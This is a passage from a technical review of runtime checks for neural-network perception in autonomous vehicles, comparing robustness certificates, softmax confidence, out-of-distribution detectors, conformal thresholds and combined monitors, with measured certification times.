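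Franco and colleagues count a certificate as a positive result, so a "false positive" in their paper is a certified error. A correct answer without a certificate is a false alarm. In the example they use to summarize their results, certified correct answers fall from about 90% to 80% of all inputs as the budget grows, while certified errors fall from about 8% to 2%. The table converts this example and two other results to percentages of all inputs, with the alarms calculated by subtraction.

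| Setting | Certified and correct | Certified error | False alarm | Caught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary example | 80 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Convolutional, ordinary training, budget about 0.003 | 75 | 1 | 18 | 6 |
| Fully connected, certified errors held to 2% | 50 | 2 | 35 | 13 |

The first row adds up to 98 because the published figures are approximate. In that example, the check removes three quarters of the errors and a ninth of the correct answers. About 2.4% of certified answers are wrong, compared with about 8% of all answers before the check. The budget in the second row is smaller than one brightness step of an 8-bit image, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing about real disturbances and works here only as a score. Certificates for small rotations and changes of scale, which the group tested on 1,000 pictures, gave similar results.

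The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones at all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Franco and colleagues measured it on unaltered signs and on signs they had blurred, rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, or shrunk to as little as a tenth of their size. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the network's accuracy in parentheses.

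| Pictures | Convolutional, adversarial training | Convolutional, ordinary training | Fully connected, 610 neurons | Fully connected, 210 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.877 (90.8%) | 0.857 (92.7%) | 0.758 (85.4%) | 0.814 (84.8%) |
| Blurred | 0.824 (85.7%) | 0.797 (91.7%) | 0.693 (80.2%) | 0.669 (77.9%) |
| Rotated | 0.772 (71.9%) | 0.690 (63.8%) | 0.665 (59.7%) | 0.704 (59.0%) |
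| Shrunk | 0.544 (38.6%) | 0.509 (38.6%) | 0.496 (24.9%) | 0.531 (27.4%) |

The radius becomes a weaker warning of error as the network's accuracy falls. On the shrunken signs, where most answers are wrong, it is hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of those signs are only about three pixels wide, which is an extreme test, but the ordinary convolutional network's radius also lost much of its ability to separate them under rotation. A threshold set in good conditions would miss a growing share of errors as errors became more common.

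Even this experiment is far from a driving system. The pictures are 32 by 32 pixels and already cropped to the sign, whereas a vehicle must first find the sign in a full frame. The networks are also much less accurate than current classifiers for the same signs.

### Why some errors have large radii

A wrong answer can have a large radius only if the network gives the same wrong answer to every nearby input. This happens when the network has learned something false about a whole region of inputs, for example because a kind of object was rare in the training data or looked different there.

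Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested networks that classify retinal scans. They altered each scan in six mild ways, such as a slight rotation or a little noise, and recorded whether the answer changed. Many wrong answers stayed the same under all six changes, even after the researchers retrained the whole network or trained it from scratch on retinal scans. This was partly because the classes occurred in different proportions in the training and test data. Correcting for this difference removed about 40% of the gap between the networks' accuracy and their stability.

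Training for robustness does not reliably make the radius a better warning of error, since it can enlarge the radii of right and wrong answers alike. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) measured median L-infinity radii of 0.00089 for correct answers and 0.00017 for errors in an ordinarily trained network. After training on adversarial examples, the medians were 0.0033 and 0.00049, and the AUROC fell from 0.829 to 0.825. In another test, with a larger network on CIFAR-10, the same kind of training raised the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955. They then designed a training method that pushes correct training examples away from the boundary and pulls misclassified ones toward it, which raised the AUROC slightly further, to 0.959.

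### Whether the radius adds anything to softmax confidence

Every classifier already provides a warning of error that takes little computation. The softmax function turns its scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the softmax confidence. The margin is just as easy to compute. The radius takes more computation, so it is worth computing for this purpose only if it warns of errors better than both. Neither Liu and colleagues' digit experiments nor Franco and colleagues' tests on unaltered and altered signs include this comparison.

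Yan and Weng compared the radius with softmax confidence on the same networks, all trained with their own method. They estimated the radius with FGSM, using a binary search to find the smallest step that changed the network's answer. This estimates the radius from above and does not prove a lower bound. The table shows the comparison, and its last two columns give the share of correct answers rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of errors.

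| Data and network | AUROC, radius | AUROC, softmax | False alarms, radius | False alarms, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.959 | 0.937 | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.948 | 0.941 | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 34.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.847 | 0.868 | 53.1% | 47.4% |

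The radius is the better warning of error on CIFAR-10, about equal on CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and worse on ImageNet. Yan and Weng write that their method consistently outperforms all the confidence scores they tested, but on ImageNet it also has a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on an ordinarily trained network (0.864). Three datasets are too few to establish a trend. Still, the ImageNet network is the closest in size to those in vehicles, and the radius did worse there even though it takes more computation.

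Yan and Weng's best evidence for the radius concerns overconfidence. Networks often assign a high softmax confidence to wrong answers, and when Yan and Weng looked only at high-confidence answers, the radius lost less of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones than the other scores did. They also found that a crude estimate of the radius detected errors nearly as well as an accurate one. If that holds generally, a warning of error doesn't need a proof, and a vehicle that computes certificates only for this purpose is wasting computation.

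Kalita and Singh explain why stability and the margin overlap so much. Let γ be the margin and Δ the list of changes in the class scores when the input changes. For the answer to flip, a rival's score has to catch up with the leader's, so together the two scores must move by at least γ. Two numbers from a list with L2 norm ‖Δ‖ can add up to at most √2·‖Δ‖, so a flip requires

γ ≤ √2·‖Δ‖.

The ordinary output already gives the margin, so testing for stability can add information only if the scores of wrong answers move more than those of right answers with the same margin. On unaltered pictures, among answers with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. Across 201 evaluations, the stability score detected errors less well on average than softmax confidence in every family of networks. These tests used mild changes rather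 than the worst possible ones, so the results do not carry over directly to the radius.

However, the radius adds nothing to the margin when the certifier uses a single Lipschitz constant L for the whole network. Such a certifier's lower bound on the radius is γ/(√2·L), and because L is the same for every frame, the bound ranks frames exactly as the margin γ does. A threshold on the bound raises the same alarms as a suitable threshold on the margin. Certifiers with a separate limit for each pair of classes, such as Tobler and colleagues', can rank frames somewhat differently, but they too use only the frame's scores. The certifiers that are easiest to run on every frame therefore add little as a warning of error. ERAN and GPUPoly analyze the network's behavior around each input and could in principle add more.

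The margin may even be enough to rank inputs by their true radii if the network was trained for robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues used a strong attack to estimate radii for 32 such networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In 30 of them, the margin and the radius put at least 84% of input pairs in the same order, on the usual interpretation of the reported rank correlations. The agreement was weaker in the other two, but a small additional network could learn a better substitute for the radius than the margin.

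Stability does help when something has distorted the network's confidence. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, the stability score beat the margin on pictures with added noise. It also separated clean inputs from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83 at an L-infinity budget of 2/255, where softmax confidence reached only 0.37. An AUROC below 0.5 means the network was usually more confident about the attacked pictures than about the clean ones. But the gain under noise did not carry over to types of disturbance that were absent when the researchers fitted the combined score, so it gives little reason to expect help in unfamiliar weather.

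Combining both signals is an obvious compromise, but adding a second signal can make the results worse. *ShiftGuard* (2026) combines softmax confidence with a picture's distance from the average of its predicted class, measured inside the network. The distance alone had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence, and adding it to a combination of confidence scores lowered the combination's AUROC to 0.881. This distance is not a robustness radius, but adding any weaker signal could have the same effect.

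Some recent papers report better results for "robustness" in a different sense. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) found that robustness scores compete well with uncertainty scores and that combining the two works better still. These scores measure how much uncertainty about the model an answer could tolerate (*Robustness and uncertainty*, 2025). They don't measure tolerance to changes in the input, so these results aren't evidence for the radius.

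### Attackers who know the threshold

Liu and colleagues believe that attackers who know about the check could hardly find adversarial examples with large radii on an accurate network. They did not test this. All four of their attacks aimed only at changing the network's answer, not at passing the check as well.

Later research gives little support to this belief. Kalita and Singh note that detectors that seem to work against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows how they work, and Tramèr's review of 14 detectors suggested the same. An informed attacker can search for a change that produces the wrong answer and also keeps that answer stable under further small changes. When Kalita and Singh tried this against their own stability score, the attack evaded detection, but it succeeded much less often than an attack that ignored the detector.

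Larger radii give more protection. With any sound check, no adversarial example can pass if it lies closer to the original frame than the sum of the original's radius and the threshold. On the convolutional MNIST network, the average certified radius is 0.0175 and the threshold is 0.01, so the sum is 0.0275, or about seven brightness steps. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius is only 0.0017, and the threshold must be smaller still for a typical correct picture to pass, so the sum is less than one brightness step. Beyond that distance, a wrong answer can be stable enough to pass, and FGSM produced many such answers on CIFAR-10 without using any information about the check.

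Ngnawé and colleagues observed that the adversarial examples in their experiments had very small margins, so a margin threshold would have flagged them. But those examples came from an attack designed to stop at the nearest boundary. An attacker who wants to pass the check would move the input farther past the boundary, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave such inputs to future research.

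## The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs instead

According to a third view, comparing the current frame with the training data matters more than measuring its distance to a boundary. A robustness check tests how the network behaves around the frame but doesn't make this comparison. A network learns from examples, so engineers have good reason to trust it only on frames that resemble those examples. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, argues that a vehicle on open roads will meet situations unlike any in its training data. The vehicle therefore needs a monitor to detect such inputs, so that it can switch off functions or drive more cautiously.

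Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of unfamiliar input in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. A novelty is an object for which the network has no class, such as a dog crossing the road when the training labels did not include dogs. In a covariate shift, the picture changes but its content does not, as in fog or when a sensor is failing. In a semantic shift, a known object appears in an unusual form, such as an overturned truck, or a pedestrian in winter clothes when all the training pictures date from summer. The network may still classify a foggy or overturned truck correctly, but it can't classify a novelty correctly.

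### How the detectors work

An OOD detector computes a familiarity score for each input and raises an alarm if the score is too low. The simplest detector uses the softmax confidence as the score, on the assumption that networks are less confident about unfamiliar inputs. To separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly, ODIN changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the confidence and divides the class scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax.

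The energy score also uses only the class scores f₁, …, f_K. Apart from its sign, it is

log(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K).

Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, whereas the energy score also depends on how high they are. For example, the scores (10, 2, 1) and (3, −5, −6) both give a softmax confidence of 99.95%, but the energy score is about 10 for the first set and 3 for the second. A detector that uses high scores as a sign of familiar inputs would therefore rate the first input as more likely to be familiar.

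Other detectors use features, which are the values of neurons inside the network. The Mahalanobis detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class in the training data. It measures how far a new input's features lie from the center of the nearest class, relative to the spread of the training features. For example, if a single feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 11 is at distance 3.

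Activation-pattern monitors record which neuron values occurred during training. One type stores the lowest and highest value of each monitored neuron and raises an alarm if a later value falls outside that range. Another type records only whether each neuron was above or below a threshold, and raises an alarm if a combination did not occur during training.

A detector can also work without the perception network. For example, an autoencoder is a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images, and a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is unfamiliar. But Ferreira and colleagues caution that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so an image that is easy for the autoencoder may still be difficult for the perception network.

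### Four kinds of frame

Familiarity and distance from a boundary are separate properties, so a frame can have any combination of the two. The examples in the table are hypothetical and assume that both checks work perfectly.

| Frame | Driving example | Robustness check | Familiarity monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, far from a boundary | A car straight ahead in clear daylight | pass | pass |
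| Familiar, near a boundary | An ordinary speed-limit sign, still so distant that 30 and 80 look alike | alarm | pass |
| Unfamiliar, near a boundary | An overturned truck that gets almost equal scores for "truck" and "barrier" | alarm | alarm |
| Unfamiliar, far from a boundary | A dog that a network without a class for dogs labels "road" by a wide margin | pass | alarm |

The dog is the strongest example for the third view. The network's answer is wrong, but no small change to the frame would alter it, so the certifier correctly issues a certificate, and a tighter certifier would do the same. The speed-limit sign shows the weakness of a familiarity monitor, which can be expected to accept an ordinary sign even if the network is close to misreading it.

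### Why distant inputs can pass a robustness check

The radius of an unfamiliar input to a ReLU network can be arbitrarily large. Franco and colleagues proved this by extending a result that Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf published in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). They take any input x and multiply all its numbers by a factor α. As α grows, αx moves in a straight line away from the origin (for a camera, an all-black frame).

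1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides. Inside each region no neuron switches on or off, so the scores follow a linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a. The matrix V and the list of constants a differ from region to region.
2. A straight line that leaves a convex region can never return to it. The ray therefore passes through a limited number of regions and then stays in the last one forever.
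3. In this last region, the gap between the scores of class k and a rival class t is α(v_k − v_t)·x + (a_k − a_t), where v_k and v_t are the rows of V for the two classes. If k is the class with the largest v·x, the first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed. Beyond some value of α, class k leads every rival, and its lead keeps growing.
4. The slope no longer changes, so the radius is the gap divided by a constant, as for a linear classifier. It too grows linearly with α.

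In the linear classifier from the first section, the radius grows in proportion to the input. With weights (3, 4) and no constant term, the input (0.4, 0.2) has a score of 2 and an L2 radius of 0.4. Multiplying the input by ten, to (4, 2), raises the score to 20 and the radius to 4. Franco and colleagues scaled one input to a real network by factors of up to 10,000 and found that the certified budget also grew linearly.

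The theorem requires that no two rows of V be identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also requires all changes within the budget to stay inside the last region, which Franco and colleagues acknowledge is less obvious. For almost every direction, however, the ray moves steadily away from the sides of the region, which leaves room for a growing budget.

Some OOD detectors have the same weakness. Hein and colleagues proved that softmax confidence approaches 100% along almost every such ray. Dividing the scores by a temperature doesn't prevent this, because the gap between them still grows without limit. A detector that measures distances between features is less prone to this, since the features usually also move away from their training values along the ray.

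The theorem has limited relevance to cameras because image formats restrict every pixel value to a fixed range, usually scaled to 0 to 1. A frame with one fully bright pixel therefore can't be scaled up at all. Both papers acknowledge this limit, and Franco and colleagues call the distant regime unlikely in practice. The theorem rules out any general guarantee that unfamiliar inputs have small radii, but only experiments can show how large the radii are for real pictures.

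### Radii of unfamiliar pictures

Franco and colleagues tested whether the radius can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar pictures. They trained small networks on traffic signs or handwritten digits and then added pictures from other collections. For the robustness check, they ran GPUPoly on 1,000 test pictures per collection at 4,000 budgets between 0 and 0.2. The AUROC here measures the separation between familiar and unfamiliar pictures rather than between right and wrong answers.

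Some of the networks were trained with outlier exposure, which adds images that belong to none of the classes and penalizes confident predictions on them. The table shows some of the results.

| Familiar data and training | Unfamiliar pictures | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Energy | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.189 |
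| Signs, outlier exposure | House numbers | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.342 |
| Signs, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.581 | 0.640 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 0.554 |
| Signs, adversarial training | House numbers | 0.837 | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.800 | 0.703 |
| Digits, ordinary training | Letters | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.914 | 0.805 | 0.819 |
| Digits, training with noise | Japanese characters | 0.874 | 0.869 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.902 |

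With outlier exposure on traffic signs, unfamiliar pictures usually had larger radii than signs, so the radius was worse than chance as a familiarity score. At a budget that certified 95% of the signs, GPUPoly also certified more than 97% of the unfamiliar pictures, while the standard detectors accepted at most 2.7% of them.

Results on the other networks were more mixed. On adversarially trained sign networks, the radius was usually somewhat worse than the standard scores, though none separated signs from CIFAR-10 pictures well. On digits, the radius sometimes beat softmax, ODIN and energy, and in the last row it beat all four detectors. Outlier exposure did not reverse the ranking for digits either, and the radius still reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94.

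Franco and colleagues say that the traffic-sign result confirms their theorem. This is doubtful, since ordinary pictures do not lie far out along a ray. Their other explanation, that outlier exposure makes the scores change less around unfamiliar pictures, is more convincing. If training makes the scores nearly equal and nearly flat, a class whose score is only slightly higher than the others can stay highest over a wide area. The certifier can then easily prove that the answer is stable, even though the network's confidence is low enough for a softmax threshold to catch the picture.

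These experiments differ greatly from driving. The traffic-sign networks had at most 84.1% accuracy on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and the unfamiliar pictures came from entirely different collections. On the road, an unfamiliar object may take up a small part of an otherwise ordinary frame.

OOD detectors can also be attacked. Hein and colleagues found that a network trained to be unsure about random noise could still be highly confident about slightly altered noise. They therefore trained it on the worst-case change to each noise image within an L-infinity distance of 0.3. A certifier can in principle prove that confidence stays low for all changes within that distance, but Franco and colleagues judge existing guarantees too weak for practical use.

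### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A good OOD detector can still be a poor safety monitor. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should reject wrong answers, whether or not the input is familiar. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it classifies correctly. Using the radius as a warning of error has the same aim.

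One objection to detecting unfamiliar inputs is that unfamiliarity has no exact starting point, so any cutoff would be arbitrary. Brightening CIFAR-10 test pictures by a factor of 2 lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, and factors of 3 and 4 lowered it to 55.2% and 37.9%. A detector that rejected every picture at a factor of 2 would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

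The more serious objection is that networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues used the known origin of each picture to simulate a perfect OOD detector in 54 combinations of datasets and networks. Even when the unfamiliar pictures showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more when the unfamiliar pictures were distorted or adversarial.

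The share of missed errors could be much larger on the road, because unfamiliar objects are rarer there than in these test sets. Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains an unfamiliar object, and a network is wrong on all of those frames and on 5% of the rest. In 100,000 frames, it makes 100 errors on frames with unfamiliar objects and 4,995 on familiar frames. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the first 100, about 2% of all errors.

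Supporters of the third view can reply that some errors are more dangerous than others. A network may misread a familiar sign for only a few frames, but one without a class for dogs will be wrong about a dog for as long as the dog is in view. This is a good reason to have an OOD detector, but not to rely on it alone.

The choice of goal also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and found that they ranked differently at finding unfamiliar inputs than at finding errors. They also improved an activation-pattern monitor by leaving out training pictures that the network misclassified. On average, the monitor then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with no visible loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise judges monitors by the errors they reject, since even training data usually include some misclassified examples.

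According to Ferreira and colleagues' survey, detectors based on the network's output have shown promise on novelties, covariate shifts and attacks, but appear to do worse at finding actual errors. In an earlier benchmark led by Ferreira, several detectors that had done well in their original papers gave unsatisfactory results.

### Using robustness bounds to build a familiarity monitor

Cheng's 2020 work combines the two kinds of check by using robustness bounds before the vehicle drives. Cheng, then at the automotive supplier DENSO, had tried activation-pattern monitors on a laboratory race track and found that they raised too many false alarms. Tiny changes in daylight could push a neuron slightly outside its recorded range.

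To fix this, the monitor records ranges instead of single values. For each training image, the algorithm computes how much each monitored neuron's value could change if every input number changed by at most Δ. It uses interval bound propagation, a fast method that carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. The monitor then stores each neuron's lowest and highest limits across all training images. If a neuron ranged over 0.2–1.5 in training and the limits widen that range to 0.1–1.7, a new value of 1.6 no longer raises an alarm. In the on/off version, a neuron whose limits lie on both sides of the threshold counts as matching either state.

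This construction provably guarantees that if the monitor raises an alarm, no training image lies within Δ of the new input. Engineers can also apply Δ to the features of an earlier layer instead of the pixels. The heavy computation happens offline, so the vehicle only has to compare neuron values with the stored ranges or patterns. Unlike in an online robustness check, the problem with loose bounds here is that they widen the stored ranges, so the monitor raises fewer alarms and may miss unfamiliar inputs.

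On the race track, the share of ordinary frames that raised an alarm fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. These alarms count as false whether or not the network's answer was correct. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no detection rates. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but hardly responded to unusual scenes. The test is preliminary, although its network steered a vehicle instead of classifying digits.

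### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Any of these scores needs a threshold, and conformal prediction can set one with a statistical guarantee. *Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a rule for abstaining. The method computes −log p for each example in a labeled calibration set, where p is the softmax probability of the true label. To include the true label 90% of the time, it sets the threshold at about the 90th percentile of these values. For a new input, it returns every label whose −log p is below the threshold. A threshold of 2.3, for example, includes every label with a probability of at least 10%.

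A second threshold determines when the system abstains. Kumar and colleagues choose it to maximize the rate of justified abstentions minus the rate of unjustified ones. The true label is unknown on the road, so the rule has to use the predicted label. It then amounts to a threshold on softmax confidence and has all the weaknesses of that score.

They tested the method with simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur on photographs and on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional object shapes that stood in for lidar data. The clearest increase in abstention within one dataset was on CIFAR-100, where the rate rose from 27% to 58% under motion blur. Their summary reports a larger rise as conditions get worse, from 13.5% to 63.4%, but the lower figure comes from ModelNet40 and the higher one from ImageNet, where the system already abstained on about half the pictures in mild conditions.

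In the same test, the guarantee itself failed under heavy motion blur. The share of CIFAR-100 pictures whose returned labels included the true one fell from 92.3% to 77.2%, well below the intended 90%. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains that such guarantees hold on average over inputs from the same source as the calibration data. Engineers can calibrate separately for each condition, but the result is not very informative for conditions with few examples. They can also reweight the calibration data to match the new conditions, but they need to know how the frequency of each kind of input has changed. Neither method helps much with situations nobody anticipated.

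### Combining several monitors

Recent work mostly recommends using several kinds of monitor together. A review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), treats OOD detection as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on sensor data, context, data flow, processing delays and the network's answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes also checking whether the features the network needs for its answer are present inside it. These features can be missing even when the frame looks normal and the network gives a confident answer.

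The most detailed test of combined monitors comes from aviation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used a small object detector to find runways in 2,212 synthetic images of landing approaches. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain, the conditions the system was designed for. The second compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. The third was an activation-pattern monitor meant to catch errors. The table gives percentages of all images.

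| Monitor | Caught errors | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image familiarity | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Activation patterns | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, nearly as many as their separate totals added together. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. However, the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images to catch errors on 9.7% of them, and rejecting the same share at random would have caught errors on about 8.2%. Only the activation-pattern monitor did much better than chance on its own.

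The familiarity monitor was more useful on corrupted images. Under the heaviest random noise, the runway detector failed on 81.6% of images. The familiarity monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, while the activation-pattern monitor caught few. In the heaviest fog, the familiarity monitor rejected about 95% of images, but the runway detector was right on about 70% of those. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in a safety-critical system.

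None of their three monitors was a robustness check. Franco and colleagues recommend pairing certificates with an OOD detector, which would cover both the distant speed-limit sign and the dog, but they leave testing the combination to future research. If either check can trigger the fallback, the vehicle will respond to false alarms from both.

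## Whether a proof can be computed between two frames

An online check is useful only if its result arrives while the vehicle can still act on it. A lidar that completes ten scans a second leaves 100 milliseconds (ms) between scans, and a camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 ms. The perception network uses part of this time, so a certifier on the same processor has only the rest.

A separate processor could check one frame while the network works on the next. If a check took 0.24 seconds, eight processors taking turns could keep up with the camera. But each result would still arrive 0.24 seconds late, and at 100 km/h a vehicle travels 6.7 meters in that time. Extra processors shorten the delay only if the algorithm can divide a single check among them.

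Researchers disagree about whether such deadlines are realistic. Liu and colleagues believed that fast, incomplete verifiers could run during operation, and noted that they had not used a graphics processor in their experiments. Wang, Huang and Zhu judge certifying single inputs too slow for most practical systems, even with approximations, in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*. A certifier's speed depends largely on whether it is an exact solver, propagates bounds or uses Lipschitz constants.

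A network small enough to check by hand shows how these methods differ. It has one input x and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.2)

The gap between the scores for "obstacle" and "clear road" is g = h₁ − h₂, and the network outputs "obstacle" when g is positive. At x = 0.5, the neurons' values are h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.3, so g = 0.2.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver splits the problem into cases, each fixing every neuron as on or off. Within each case the network is linear, so the lowest possible gap is easy to find.

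With a budget of 0.1, x can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Both neurons stay on over this range, so there is only one case to check, in which g = (2x − 0.5) − (x − 0.2) = x − 0.3. The gap g is lowest at x = 0.4, where it equals 0.1, so it never reaches zero and the solver certifies the input.

With a budget of 0.3, x can fall to 0.2, and h₁ switches off at x = 0.25, so there are now two cases. In the case where both neurons are on, g falls to −0.05 at x = 0.25, so the solver has found a change that alters the answer. The true radius is 0.2, because g reaches zero at x = 0.3.

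Practical solvers use one of two formulations. Mixed-integer linear programming gives each neuron a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical reasoning about combinations of on and off neurons with arithmetic within those combinations. Both can rule out many combinations without examining each one, but at worst the work still doubles with every neuron that can switch.

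Liu and colleagues measured 11 seconds per exact check for a network of about 100 neurons on a desktop computer with an Intel i9-9900K processor. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels about 300 meters in that time. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, ran the SMT solver Marabou on a small convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits. Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per picture.

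### Bound propagation

Bound propagation avoids the cases by limiting each neuron's value. The simplest version is interval bound propagation, the method behind Cheng's familiarity monitor, and it treats each neuron separately. For the hand-sized network and a budget of 0.1, it works as follows:

1. The input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Therefore 2x − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and x − 0.2 lies between 0.2 and 0.4. ReLU leaves these limits unchanged because they are positive. It would replace a negative limit with zero.
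3. The gap is lowest when h₁ has its lowest value and h₂ its highest, which gives 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The highest possible gap is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The lower limit is negative, so the check raises an alarm, although the exact solver showed that the gap never falls below 0.1. The error arises in the last step, which combines the lowest h₁, 0.3, with the highest h₂, 0.4. No single x can produce both values, because the two neurons rise and fall together. With a budget of 0.05, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.05 and certifies the input. The largest budget it can certify is about 0.067, a third of the true radius.

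For a fully connected layer with weight matrix W and constants b, the algorithm represents the input ranges by their midpoints c and half-widths r. Before ReLU, the output ranges have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix products, while the ordinary network needs one. The amount of computation does not depend on the budget or the frame.

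Tighter versions track how neurons depend on one another. ERAN's fast mode uses zonotopes, shapes that record which uncertainties neurons share. CROWN, another widely used method, bounds each neuron by linear formulas in the input. In the example, a linear formula would preserve the relation h₁ − h₂ = x − 0.3 and give the exact answer. When a neuron can switch within the budget, these methods must approximate its bend, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

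### Lipschitz margins and GloRo networks

A Lipschitz certifier relies on a limit L on how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change. L is computed before the vehicle drives. Tobler and colleagues obtain it by multiplying together one number per layer. For every layer but the last, this number is the operator norm, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch any input. For the last layer, it is the L2 norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it adds no factor.

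Suppose a network has two hidden layers, each with an operator norm of 2, and the last factor is also 2, so L = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the frame's margin is 1.2, the certified radius is 1.2/8 = 0.15. A budget of 0.1 can reduce the margin by at most 0.8, so the frame passes. A budget of 0.2 could reduce it by up to 1.6, which is more than the margin, so the check raises an alarm.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson designed their globally robust, or GloRo, networks (2021) around this test. A GloRo network has an extra output for abstaining, ⊥, whose score is the highest that any other class could reach relative to the top class. Suppose "obstacle" scores 3.0 and "clear road" scores 1.8, with L = 8. At a budget of 0.1, ⊥ scores 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so "obstacle" still has the highest score. At a budget of 0.2, ⊥ scores 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4, so the network abstains. Training includes ⊥, so the network learns to keep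 its margins large relative to its Lipschitz constants.

Without such training, the product is often far too large, because multiplying the factors assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum, which rarely happens in a real network. In the hand-sized network, the first layer has an operator norm of √5 and the last factor is √2, so L is about 3.16 and the certified radius is 0.2/3.16, or about 0.063. The actual slope of the gap never exceeds 1, and the true radius is 0.2.

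### Measured times

The table compares average times for checking one input at one budget. The figures for Marabou and intervals come from Manginas and colleagues, those for ERAN from Liu and colleagues, and the one for Lipschitz margins from Tobler and colleagues.

| Check | Network | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Marabou) | MNIST, small convolutional | AMD EPYC server | 314 s |
| Exact (ERAN) | MNIST, about 100 neurons | Intel i9-9900K desktop | 11 s |
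| Zonotopes (ERAN) | MNIST, about 100 neurons | Intel i9-9900K desktop | 0.24 s |
| Zonotopes (ERAN) | CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Intel i9-9900K desktop | 1.7 s |
| Intervals | two six-layer convolutional networks, 240-by-320-pixel driving frames | AMD EPYC server | 0.09 s |
| Lipschitz margins | fully connected, up to 1,664 hidden neurons | 2021 MacBook Pro | 0.008 s |

The times were measured on different computers, so only large differences are meaningful. The exact solvers miss the lidar's deadline by a factor of a hundred or more, even on networks that only recognize digits. ERAN's zonotopes also miss it on most of Liu and colleagues' networks, although they took 0.073 seconds on the smallest convolutional one. Only the Lipschitz check meets the camera's deadline, taking 8 ms including the time to read the scores from text and print the result.

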